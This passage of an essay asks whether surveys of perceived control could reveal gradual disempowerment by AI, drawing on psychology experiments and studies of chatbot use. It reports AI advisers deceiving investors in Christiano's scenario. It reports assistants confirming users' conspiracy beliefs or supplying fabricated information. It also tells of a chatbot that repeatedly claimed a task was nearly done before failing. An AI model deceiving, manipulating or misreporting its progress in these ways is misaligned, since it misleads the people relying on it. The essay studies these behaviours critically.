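A transfer of authority could raise the chance score on Levenson's scale and leave the powerful-others score unchanged. If a bank's software rejects a loan applicant without explanation, for example, the applicant may blame bad luck, especially if a friend in similar circumstances got the loan. Rotter's definition of external control, as *Differenzierung des Konstruktes* (1979) quotes it, includes outcomes that seem unpredictable because the surrounding forces are so complex. That describes many encounters with AI quite well, but Levenson's scale has no separate score for it.

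People's answers to all of these statements depend on what they notice. In Christiano's story, advisers deceive investors about the effect of their money, so the investors would agree that their plans work out and disagree that powerful people run their lives.

### American students from 1960 to 2002

The largest recorded shift in locus of control happened well before modern AI. Twenge, Zhang and Im (2004), in *It's Beyond My Control*, collected average scores from dissertations that had measured locus of control between 1960 and 2002. The scores came from 97 samples of American college students (18,310 people) and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14 (6,554 children). This method, which Twenge and Campbell (2008) call cross-temporal meta-analysis, compares people of about the same age who answered in different years, so a trend cannot come from the respondents getting older.

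Scores became more external by about 0.80 standard deviations among both the students and the children. The average student in 2002 had a more external score than 80 percent of students in the early 1960s. That is a large change, though students' scores still varied far more within any one year than between years. The year in which people were born or answered explained 14 percent of the variance.

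Dissertations have an advantage here, since students generally have to submit them even if the results are uninteresting. But their participants are not a random sample of the population, and the kind of person who went to college changed a great deal over those decades. The children's scores make this change a less likely explanation, because nearly all American children of that age were in school in both 1960 and 2002.

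Twenge and colleagues favour an alienation model, in which people became more cynical, more individualistic and more prone to self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming outside forces for failure). Individualism could plausibly have had the opposite effect, by teaching young people that they were in charge of their own lives. The data show when scores changed but cannot establish which cultural change caused this.

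In many respects, young Americans had more control in 2002 than earlier generations had. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in employment and voting in the mid-1960s, the voting age fell to 18 in 1971, and the government stopped drafting young men into the army in 1973. From 1974, lenders could no longer legally refuse a woman credit because of her sex. But the share of workers in unions fell by more than half and income inequality grew, so ordinary people may have lost some collective influence over the economy. No one measured human influence over those years. Researchers in this field study beliefs partly because, as Neupert and Bellingtier (2020) note in *Control and Cognition*, a person's actual control is often unknown.

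The shift looks like a false alarm for personal control, but it is harder to say for collective influence. A third possibility is that people became more aware of limits that had always existed. Cobb-Clark and Schurer cite a study by Doherty and Baldwin, who followed American men and women through the 1970s. Men's scores stayed fairly stable, but women's became more external by just under one standard deviation between 1969 and 1978, and demographic factors such as marriage and occupation did not explain the change. American women gained legal rights during that decade, but perhaps the women's movement made more of them conscious of the barriers they still faced. If so, their scores got worse while their actual control improved. The same could happen to people who learned more about how AI systems were making decisions for them.

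A false alarm could still do harm. Twenge and colleagues point out that people with an external locus of control tend to do worse at school, feel more helpless and manage stress less well. People who think voting and protest are useless are also less likely to try them, which may reduce their actual influence.

### Older and younger adults since the 1990s

More recent data show different trends for older and younger adults. idw's *Today's older adults perceive more control over their lives than earlier generations* (2018) reports a study by Johanna Drewelies and co-authors that compared two national samples of Americans, one from 1995–96 and one from 2013–14. They matched 2,223 people aged 23 to 75 from each sample by age and gender. Older adults in the later sample felt fewer outside constraints than those in the earlier one, and the difference was particularly clear among women. Younger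 adults in the later sample felt more constrained and had a weaker sense of mastery than people their age had 18 years earlier.

The group has obtained similar results for older adults in Germany and the Netherlands. Gerstorf, Drewelies and colleagues (2019), in *Cohort Differences in Adult-Life Trajectories of Internal and External Control Beliefs*, found that later generations reported a stronger sense of internal control, kept it better as they aged and reported fewer external constraints. Better health is one plausible reason for the gains in later life, because chronic illness tends to weaken people's sense of control.

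A national average could hide this, because gains among older people would cancel out losses among younger ones. This matters for AI because young people competing for entry-level jobs might well be the first to lose influence, while pensioners benefit from cheaper services.

### Do life events change people's scores?

Cobb-Clark and Schurer tested how much the same people's scores changed over time, using a large Australian household survey that included the mastery statements in 2003, 2004 and 2007. Among the 8,351 people who answered in both 2003 and 2007, the average change was about zero. The correlation between people's 2003 and 2007 scores was 0.52, higher than for life satisfaction (0.43) but well below that for being Catholic (0.91).

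They then examined 19 life events, including marriage, promotion, dismissal and the death of a husband, wife or child. No single event was associated with a change of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, and many, such as widowhood and being the victim of a crime, had no significant effect. Men whose finances got much worse became more external by 0.18 standard deviations, or about a point and a half on the index. Women who reported an exceptional run of problems with work or money changed by 0.39 standard deviations, but there were only 23 of them. These data did not support the psychologist Martin Seligman's proposal that uncontrollable events produce helplessness. If anything, events that people could partly control, such as having a child, had larger effects.

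These results describe the average person better than they describe individuals. About a quarter of the respondents changed by more than one standard deviation in four years, and a correlation of 0.52 allows for a lot of change, though some of the measured change must be random error in the answers. Bellingtier and Neupert (2020), in *Feeling Young and in Control*, cite evidence that people's control beliefs also vary from day to day.

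The strongest challenge used the same Australian survey. In *Taking Back Control*, Clark and Zhu (2023) pointed out that Cobb-Clark and Schurer had only measured correlations. Someone who retires because of poor health may feel less in control because of the illness, and this could hide any benefit of retirement. Clark and Zhu therefore compared people whose pension eligibility differed because Australia had raised its pension age gradually. At 64, a woman born in early 1943 could already draw the state pension, but one born in 1951 had to wait another year. They estimated that retirement made people's locus of control more internal by 0.57 standard deviations, far more than any single event in the earlier study.

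The estimate applies only to people who retired because they had reached pension age, about 15 percent of the older people in the data. Still, it complicates the use of mastery scores to detect gradual disempowerment. In accounts of that risk, people lose influence partly because the economy stops needing their work. The retired Australians had left paid work, yet on average they felt more in control of their lives. If governments paid people a comfortable income after AI had taken their jobs, mastery scores might rise just as employers and the state lost a reason to listen to them.

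Losing a job without such security has the opposite effect. In *Biased by Success and Failure*, Preuss and Hennecke (2018) studied Germans who lost their jobs when a plant closed. Their sense of control was 0.3 standard deviations lower while they were unemployed, regardless of how long they were out of work, but job loss had no lasting effect. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that unemployment changes the answers people give, not the underlying trait. Clark and Zhu also describe a Canadian experiment in which welfare recipients who received a subsidy for working had a stronger sense of internal control three years later. These studies suggest that people's sense of control depends on whether their circumstances are secure and under their own management, which work can help or hinder.

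### A stable trait as an alarm

A stable score is useful for an alarm because a run of divorces or dismissals will not set it off. But the stability of scores in Australia between 2003 and 2007 is evidence only of specificity. Australia had no general loss of human influence in those years, so the data cannot show whether scores would have responded to one.

Scores are very stable within people, yet they changed a lot between 1960 and 2002. One explanation is that people form these beliefs when they are young and then mostly keep them. In the research that Cobb-Clark and Schurer review, locus of control develops in childhood and settles in adolescence. If so, a loss of influence might appear in scores mainly as generations who grew up with less influence replaced older ones.

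This would make a national average very slow to change. Suppose adults are spread evenly over 60 birth years, and everyone who reaches adulthood from now on has a sense of control half a standard deviation weaker than earlier generations. Each year one-sixtieth of the adult population is replaced, so the average falls by 0.5/60, or about 0.008 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone can produce a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between two surveys. The decline would take more than ten years to stand out, even though the change among young people was large from the start.

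Researchers could detect a decline in perceived control much sooner by comparing people of the same age in different years, as Twenge and colleagues did. But students' scores were already becoming more external by about 0.02 standard deviations a year between 1960 and 2002, and young adults' sense of mastery was weaker in 2013–14 than in 1995–96. Both changes came before AI systems could have had much to do with them. A further decline among the young would therefore suggest an effect of AI only if it were faster than these earlier trends, or if it were concentrated among people whose schools, employers or governments had handed decisions to AI.

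## How the feeling of control separates from control

Survey researchers can rarely check whether respondents who feel in control actually are. Psychologists can check this in a laboratory, because they set how much a person's actions affect the outcome. They ask people how much control they had and compare the answers with the actual amount.

### The control formula

In these experiments, a person's actual control is the chance of an outcome when the person acts, minus the chance of the same outcome when the person does not act. Psychologists call the difference ΔP, or delta P. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* (2018) sets it out in terms of four counts:

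ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here a is the number of times the person acted and the outcome followed, and b is the number of times the person acted and it didn't. When the person did nothing, the outcome happened c times and did not happen d times.

Suppose a woman sits in front of a button and a light for 40 rounds and can press the button or not in each round. She presses it in 24 rounds, and the light comes on in 18 of them (75 percent). She doesn't press it in the other 16, and the light comes on in 12 of them (also 75 percent). ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so she has no control over the light, although it came on 30 times. If it had come on in only 4 of the 16 rounds without a press, ΔP would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

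The formula measures something like human influence, but only for one person, one kind of action and one outcome. The same person can therefore have a high ΔP for one thing and zero for another. The nurse whose software draws up her shifts has a lot of control over which of the listed shifts she works. The ward's staff also ask for the same colleagues every night, but that request has a ΔP of zero because the list is the same whether they ask or not. If a pollster asks her about control in general, her answer depends on which of these outcomes comes to mind.

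Calculating ΔP also requires information that people rarely have. The woman can only learn that the button does nothing by leaving it alone often enough to see the light come on anyway. If she pressed it in all 40 rounds, the light would come on about 30 times and she would have nothing to compare that with. People who always vote or always complain to the manager have much the same problem.

### The button and the light

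Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson ran the best-known experiments of this kind with American students in 1979. In each round, students chose whether to press a button and watched for a green light. Afterwards they estimated how much control the button had given them. In one experiment the button had no effect, and the light came on in 75 percent of rounds for some students and 25 percent for others. In another the button also had no effect, and the light came on in half the rounds, but some students won money when it came on and others lost money when it did not.

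Mildly depressed students accurately judged how much control they had over a light. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often or when it brought them money, and underestimated the control they had when they didn't want the outcome. Alloy and Abramson subtitled their paper "Sadder but Wiser?", and the idea that depressed people see their own control more clearly became known as depressive realism.

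Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) did not confirm that idea in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, which repeated the button task with 248 people online and 134 students. Online participants with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result. Among the students, depression made little difference.

The effect of frequent good outcomes has held up much better. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* describes it as a regular finding, known as the outcome density effect. When the light comes on 75 percent of the time whether or not people act, they think they have at least moderate control, but when it rarely comes on, their estimates are close to zero. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports the same pattern among people with and without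 the disorder.

According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, the illusion appears mainly when the outcome is both wanted and frequent, and how often a person presses may account for part of it. Suppose the woman presses in 36 of the 40 rounds. She will see the light follow a press about 27 times and come on without one about three times. The light comes on in 75 percent of rounds either way, but 27 coincidences make a much stronger impression than three. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, cite evidence that instructions to think analytically reduce the illusion, so people can partly correct for it.

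Relative disempowerment resembles the light that comes on 75 percent of the time whatever people do, because good things keep happening but no longer depend on people's actions. If the laboratory result carries over, people would keep feeling in control for as long as the good things kept coming. That would also help explain why satisfaction with freedom follows household finances in Gallup's data. But the result may not carry over, because the light is a trivial outcome in a session lasting less than an hour, and people have years to work out how much influence they have over their wages or through their votes.

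### Langer's lottery tickets

Another line of research began in 1975, when the psychologist Ellen Langer proposed the term "illusion of control" for an unjustifiably high expectation of personal success. In one of her studies, 53 office workers each paid a dollar for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player, and the winner would get the whole $53. Langer let 27 workers choose their card and gave the other 26 a card that matched one a chooser had picked. Shortly before the draw, she asked what price they would sell their ticket for. Choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96.

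Every ticket had a one in 53 chance of winning $53, so it was worth a dollar. A price of $8.67 would make sense if the chance were about one in six. In another study, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 percent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others.

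Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results almost from the start. Clark and Wohl describe a Canadian team, led by Robert Ladouceur, that struggled to find the effect with coin tosses and dice. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, points to four experiments from 1995 that also cast doubt on the effect.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran the largest test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. They pointed out that Langer's office workers might have kept their cards because they liked the player, or because they would have hated to sell a card that then won, without believing that their cards were more likely to win. So they asked people directly. In the first experiment, half the participants chose three numbers from one to six and the other half received three at random, which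 gave everyone an even chance of a small prize. On a nine-point scale of how likely they felt they were to win, choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. Choice made no difference in the first nine experiments, whether participants were betting on a roulette wheel or picking one of several identical chocolates. When a choice did improve people's chances, their ratings went up.

In some later experiments, a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, and a minority of choosers rated their own box as more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues asked for ratings both before and after the choice, and found that these people already believed one box was lucky and then picked it. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. About 22 percent of those who had chosen a box rated the three boxes as unequally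 likely to win, as did 22 percent of those who received one at random and 21 percent of those who had not yet chosen or received one. People who believed in horoscopes or lucky numbers were more likely to give unequal ratings.

*The deployment of personal luck* (2002), however, reports that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and more likely to win. Clark and Wohl also doubt that boxes and dice capture what happens in a real lottery, where people pick family birthdays because the numbers already mean something to them. But the later experiments are more convincing on the narrow question of whether a meaningless choice makes people feel in control, because they were much larger and the researchers published their plans in advance.

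Klusowski and colleagues' results suggest that a trivial choice does little on its own to create a feeling of control. This makes one version of the gradual-loss story less likely, in which a company or government hides a loss of influence by offering people endless menus. A menu of things people like can still satisfy them, as the nurse's list did, because people can be satisfied without being mistaken about the odds.

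### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice that they did not get what they chose. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even when the count included everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

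Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later tried the same method on political opinions. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, they asked 162 voters to fill in a questionnaire on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly altered some answers so that the total supported the opposing side, then asked the voters to explain their positions. Voters detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent accepted the altered total as their own.

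By the control formula, the participants had lost control over the result, because the photograph in their hand no longer depended on their choice. They did not notice, even though they received it within seconds. This is a failure of sensitivity under conditions that seem favourable for noticing. It makes the deceived investors in Christiano's story seem less far-fetched, because their advisers would only need to return a result close enough to the request.

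The experiments are a limited guide to larger losses of control. The faces were fairly similar, the choice had no consequences, and few people expect a researcher to trick them by sleight of hand. Someone who asked for a mortgage and received a car loan would notice. People are most at risk of missing a switch when they have weak preferences or can't easily compare the result with what they asked for, as with many political choices.

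### Settings that do nothing

Some "close door" buttons in lifts and some crosswalk buttons have no effect, but people keep pressing them. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and co-authors gave some people browsing a Twitter feed a slider that was supposed to set how popular the posts were. For some of these people, the slider only shuffled the feed at random. They were still more satisfied than people with no slider, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and they found ways to explain how the posts matched the setting.

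A stricter test found a much smaller effect than this early result. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, gave 762 American adults a minute with a feed and either a working slider, a useless one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same seven-point scale, between people with a working slider and people with a randomly ordered feed and no setting.

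The average effect was small partly because fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it. The researchers estimated that, among those who did, the useless slider raised the chance of feeling in control from about 8 percent to 12 percent. It did at least as well as the working one. Satisfaction increased only among people who had moved the slider, and it increased because they felt more in control. Hsu and colleagues think this fits an expectation effect, in which people believe that the slider will improve the feed and then see what they expected. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users also found small effects. In the 2018 study, people saw only ten posts unless they moved the slider, so even the useless version had the real effect of showing them more posts.

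Placebo effects may be larger when people badly want control. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can set off an attack. Patients given a dial that they believed would reduce the gas had fewer symptoms and less anxiety than patients without one, although the dial did nothing. These patients had much more at stake than people scrolling for a minute, and they had been assured that the dial worked.

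Hsu and colleagues' sliders also changed the feed immediately, so users could see whether anything happened. Many real settings, such as a request to see fewer posts of some kind, have a delayed effect or one that users can't check. Users would have the most trouble telling a useless setting from a working one in these cases.

### Adaptive preferences

In all these experiments, people misjudged what their actions did. People can also judge their situation correctly and stay satisfied because their wishes have changed. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such a wish an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to what is available without the person intending it.

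Suppose a man can choose between two towns and prefers the first, which then closes to newcomers. Initially he is dissatisfied with the second, but after some years he says he never really liked the first. If a pollster asks, he says he is satisfied with his freedom to choose, as he was when he had two options. His perceived control may recover too, since he once again gets whatever he tries to get. Both answers are true, but they don't show that he has lost an option.

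The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty or oppression learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to limit their desires to what seems possible, so a measure based on satisfaction will understate what they lack. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Widows in Bengal were among the most deprived people in society, and Sen thought they had come to accept their condition as normal. A similar process may contribute to the high satisfaction with freedom that Gallup finds in some countries with few political freedoms.

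However, it can be reasonable to revise one's wishes. A climber who loses the use of her legs and takes up chess acts sensibly, and nobody should discount her satisfaction. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from what he called character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's desires that the Stoics recommended. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people often have good reason to follow preferences they formed by adapting, provided that they would endorse them on reflection. Sen's argument can also lead to arrogance. A researcher who overrides the answers of satisfied people needs some evidence that they adapted, apart from a belief that they ought to be unhappy.

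Under the test Elster proposed, necessity did not shape a person's wish if she still wants what she has when she is free to have the alternative. For the man with the two towns, this means reopening the first one. If he moves there, or at least starts wanting to, his contentment depended on the closure. He will stay if he has come to know and love the second town. A hospital could run the same test on the nurse's ward. Suppose that her colleagues stopped asking for fixed night teams a year after their request failed. The manager could draw up the roster himself for three months and invite requests. If the nurses asked for fixed night teams again, they had stopped asking because they were resigned to not getting them.

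The test has a serious weakness for detecting gradual disempowerment. After a long time without an option, people may not want it even when it is restored, because they have forgotten how to use it or have become afraid of it. The test would then classify the most complete adaptation as a free preference. It also requires someone who can restore the option, and no one could do so if people had permanently lost their influence. Researchers could ask respondents to imagine having the option back, but the respondents' wishes would already have changed.

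People do not always adapt to having less freedom. Afghan women's satisfaction with their freedom dropped sharply nearly two years after the Taliban takeover. If their wishes had been adjusting to their options, satisfaction should have been recovering by then. Two years may be too short for that adjustment, and most of the women could remember going to school or work.

### Automation in a simulated cockpit

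People also notice a loss of control to machines, at least under some conditions. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues asked 13 people with no particular expertise in flying to supervise an aircraft in a simulator at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the task was to choose a new heading, set it on the controls and press a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three steps. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also set it, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything while the participant watched.

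After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. People tend to perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement, an effect called intentional binding. Longer estimates should therefore indicate a weaker sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. After every nine rounds, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

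With each step of automation, participants estimated the delay to be longer and rated causation lower. The two measures had a strong negative correlation within individual participants, averaging −0.84, though each person's correlation was calculated from only four points.

At three of the levels, the manoeuvre happened only if the participant pressed the button, so participants' control over whether it happened was the same at all three. Yet they felt less responsible for the outcome as the computer took over the decision about where to turn. This is encouraging for surveys, because accounts of gradual disempowerment predict that people will often keep a final action, such as a signature, after losing the authority to decide.

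However, there are reasons to doubt that the time estimates measure agency. Automation had no significant effect at the shortest delay. At the highest level of automation, participants did not press a button themselves, so they estimated the gap between a light and the message, which is a different task. The psychologist Marc Buehner also reported in 2012 that people perceive a shorter gap even when a machine presses the button, as long as they see the press as the cause of what follows. If so, the estimates may reflect beliefs about cause and effect in general, not a sense of one's own agency. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) add in *Preserving Sense of Agency* that recent work has questioned whether such implicit measures predict how people fare with a technology.

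The direct ratings avoid these problems but are weaker evidence than they look. A participant who had watched the computer do everything could hardly claim to have caused the manoeuvre, so her low rating may have accurately described events without reflecting any feeling of loss.

Yang and colleagues used only direct questions. They described four household robots to 21 people, most of them young women at an American university, and asked how much agency they would feel with each. On a five-point scale, ratings were highest for a robot the user steered. They were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted on its own after the user had taught it, 2.0 points lower for one steered by a hired operator, and 1.9 points lower for one that acted on its own under the manufacturer's program. The ratings depended less on whether the robot acted by itself than on who had decided what it would do.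 But the survey told participants who had decided, and none of them used a robot. Research on people who work with AI assistants shows more directly what happens when people have to find this out for themselves.

### When felt control follows real control

Quick feedback helps people judge their control accurately. In the simulator, the message came within 2.25 seconds, while a voter may wait years to see what a policy does and then be unable to separate its effects from everything else. But the students in front of the green light had instant feedback and still misjudged their control, because they judged it by how often the light came on. To be useful, feedback must also show what happens when a person does nothing or asks for something else, as it did on the nurse's ward.

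People also need to see the loss. The simulator participants could watch the computer set the heading, and Yang and colleagues named the person in charge of each robot. In the choice blindness experiments, the researchers concealed the swap, and participants mostly missed it. An AI system can take over a decision without changing the visible part of the process, so that people fill in the same form and the same official signs it. An organisation could tell people which decisions it had handed over to AI, but it might have little reason to.

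The remaining condition is that people remember an alternative. Each participant in the simulator worked at all four levels of automation and so could compare them directly. People who had used only the highest level might have given quite different ratings. Similarly, a nurse who joined the ward after the software arrived has never had a manager who could change the roster, so she may not see the lack of one as a loss.

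A loss of influence might not show up first among the young, even though they have not yet settled their beliefs about control. They would form those beliefs under the new arrangements, but they would have no earlier experience to compare them with, and no experiment has tested which effect is stronger. A survey could separate the two effects by asking staff at many workplaces how much their actions matter, before and after scheduling software arrives. If perceived control fell among people who had worked under both systems but newcomers gave high ratings, the average would recover through staff turnover, without anyone regaining influence.

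## What people report when AI shares their decisions

Millions of people now ask AI assistants what to say to a partner, whether to leave a job or how to answer a difficult email. They choose to ask and can ignore the reply, but nobody tells them how much of the decision they have given away. These conversations therefore test whether people notice a loss of control that they invited.

### Three kinds of distortion

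In the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their coauthors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, had written the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit. The four call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

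The paper gives the example of a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might distort his value judgment by pressing him to put economic needs above the environment when he would not have done so on his own. Or he might know the facts and what he thinks of the development, but ask the assistant to write his public comment because he is short of time. If the comment does not reflect his position, his action is distorted.

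Situational disempowerment differs from a loss of human influence. A man whose comment expressed his views perfectly would count as empowered even if the council ignored every comment. So would the nurse, because she understands her roster and acts on her own wishes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Their study is useful here because it shows how people rate an assistant that may have taken part of a decision away from them.

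Because the researchers could not see users' real values or what users did after a conversation, they measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make distortion more likely. A small AI model first discarded conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, severe means that the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. For value judgments, it means that the user systematically leaves moral questions to the assistant. For actions, it means that the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

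The researchers found that more than 95 percent of these ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation as mild would pass whenever the human rater chose none, mild or moderate. The first model also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered. The figures can therefore show which patterns are common and which are rare, but not their exact rates.

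Anthropic estimates that roughly one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential appeared in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

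These figures are shares of conversations, but a survey counts people. Suppose that 1,000 users have 130 conversations each in a year. At a rate of one in 1,300, about 100 of their 130,000 conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Those might involve 100 different people, or five people with 20 conversations each. A survey of all 1,000 users might detect an effect on 100 people but would almost certainly miss an effect on five. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not tell which is closer to the truth. Anthropic says that the patterns most often involve people who seek guidance repeatedly, which points towards the smaller number.

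The users had generally asked for what the AI gave them. In the typical case of action distortion, someone asked what to say, received a complete message and sent it with little or no change. Users rarely objected, though they objected more often over actions than over value judgments.

### Ratings before and after regret

Claude.ai users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the percentage of positive ratings in each group of conversations with the baseline percentage for the whole sample. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

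| Kind of distortion | Approval where there was potential for it | Approval where it appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The evidence that people notice when an assistant has distorted their values or actions, as opposed to their beliefs, is weaker than it looks. The researchers identified distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, such as a user writing that the message she sent "wasn't me". Someone who writes that is unlikely to press the thumbs-up button, so the low approval is partly a result of how the researchers defined the group. The low approval shows that people who have noticed a problem are unhappy about it, but not how many people noticed.

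The result for beliefs does not have this weakness, because a user could show signs of a distorted belief without regretting anything. In the cases the researchers summarise, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions. Most still held the beliefs, and such conversations received higher ratings than average. These users resemble the deceived investors in Christiano's story.

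A survey's results would therefore depend on its timing and its questions. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a message to her sister, sends it unchanged and gives the conversation a thumbs-up. A pollster who calls that evening will find her content. A month later, her sister has stopped speaking to her and she regrets the message. If the pollster now asks whether she would let an assistant write to her family again, she may say no. But if the pollster asks whether she is satisfied with her freedom to choose what to do with her life, she will probably say yes, since she was free to write the message herself. If the assistant had instead falsely convinced her that her sister was plotting against her, she might never regret the message, and surveying her later would not reveal the problem.

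The ratings have other limits as evidence about what people feel. Users choose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic expects the sample to overrepresent unusually helpful and unusually bad ones. All of the users were using one company's product. A rating also applies to a whole conversation, and the researchers did not know how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to her. They found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises simply because people give higher ratings to conversations about their personal lives.

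Changes over time were even harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers considered whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to confide, or whether different people had started giving ratings. As assistants improved, users may also have had fewer simple failures to complain about, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

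Christiano's worry about organisations that aim at reported satisfaction also applies to AI companies, which train assistants with a preference model that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to help write 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best from increasingly large sets of them. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the sets grew. In this small, artificial test, the training signal did not make the problem much worse, as users' raw ratings might have suggested it would, but it did not correct it either.

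### People who feel more capable

Ratings record a reaction to one conversation. To learn how regular use affects people's sense of their own abilities, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people who used a chatbot every day, 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. In mid-2025 the main participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In each country they also held four joint interviews, each with a participant and a friend or relative, and later spoke to four participants again.

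The most common report was of a stronger sense of being able to shape one's own life. The researchers sorted the gains into five kinds of agency:

- **Instrumental:** completing particular tasks
- **Cognitive:** thinking clearly and forming opinions
- **Affective:** understanding and managing emotions
- **Relational:** dealing with other people
- **Structural:** navigating and shaping complex systems and institutions

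Participants mentioned structural gains less often than other kinds, and most of the structural gains they did mention were in navigating institutions. A father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism services so he could judge whether his son's clinicians were any good, and said he no longer felt out of control. He could now get more from the services on offer, but neither he nor other parents had gained any say over which services existed.

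The participants seem to have recognised this difference. They generally did not feel that using AI gave them any power over government, the job market or the technology itself, and a woman in Germany spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about its effects on society. If people elsewhere feel the same, AI could raise scores on questions about control over one's own life while scores on questions about citizens' influence stayed level or fell. That would be a reason to use scales that score the two separately, such as Reid and Ware's or Paulhus's.

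Failures did little to weaken the gains. A business owner called Rhonda in the paper asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in much more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. So perceived control may not fall when an AI system fails people, provided they credit it with enough successes.

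The largest gains were among people whose daily lives were unpredictable or who had little support from family and friends. In the Claude.ai data, disempowerment potential was higher when users showed signs of distress. The two studies covered different people and products, so they do not show that the same users felt more capable and were more at risk. If the same users were in both groups, average scores for perceived control could rise fastest among those most at risk.

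Beacock and colleagues could not check whether the gains were real. One woman credited her chatbot with getting an abusive manager fired, but the researchers had only her account and could not know whether she would have succeeded without the chatbot. They also had not measured anyone's sense of agency before participants started using AI, so comparisons with earlier years relied on memory. The joint interviews allowed a partial check of what people said about their behaviour, but only for a dozen participants.

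The study included only daily users, which also favoured positive reports, because it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt less capable and given it up. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, led the research, and Google sells a chatbot, though the paper says that some of the gains may be illusory and that participants feared losing skills. Some people who already felt in charge of their lives reported no gain. The study shows that regular users can feel more capable, but does not estimate how many people do.

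### Writers who keep the last word

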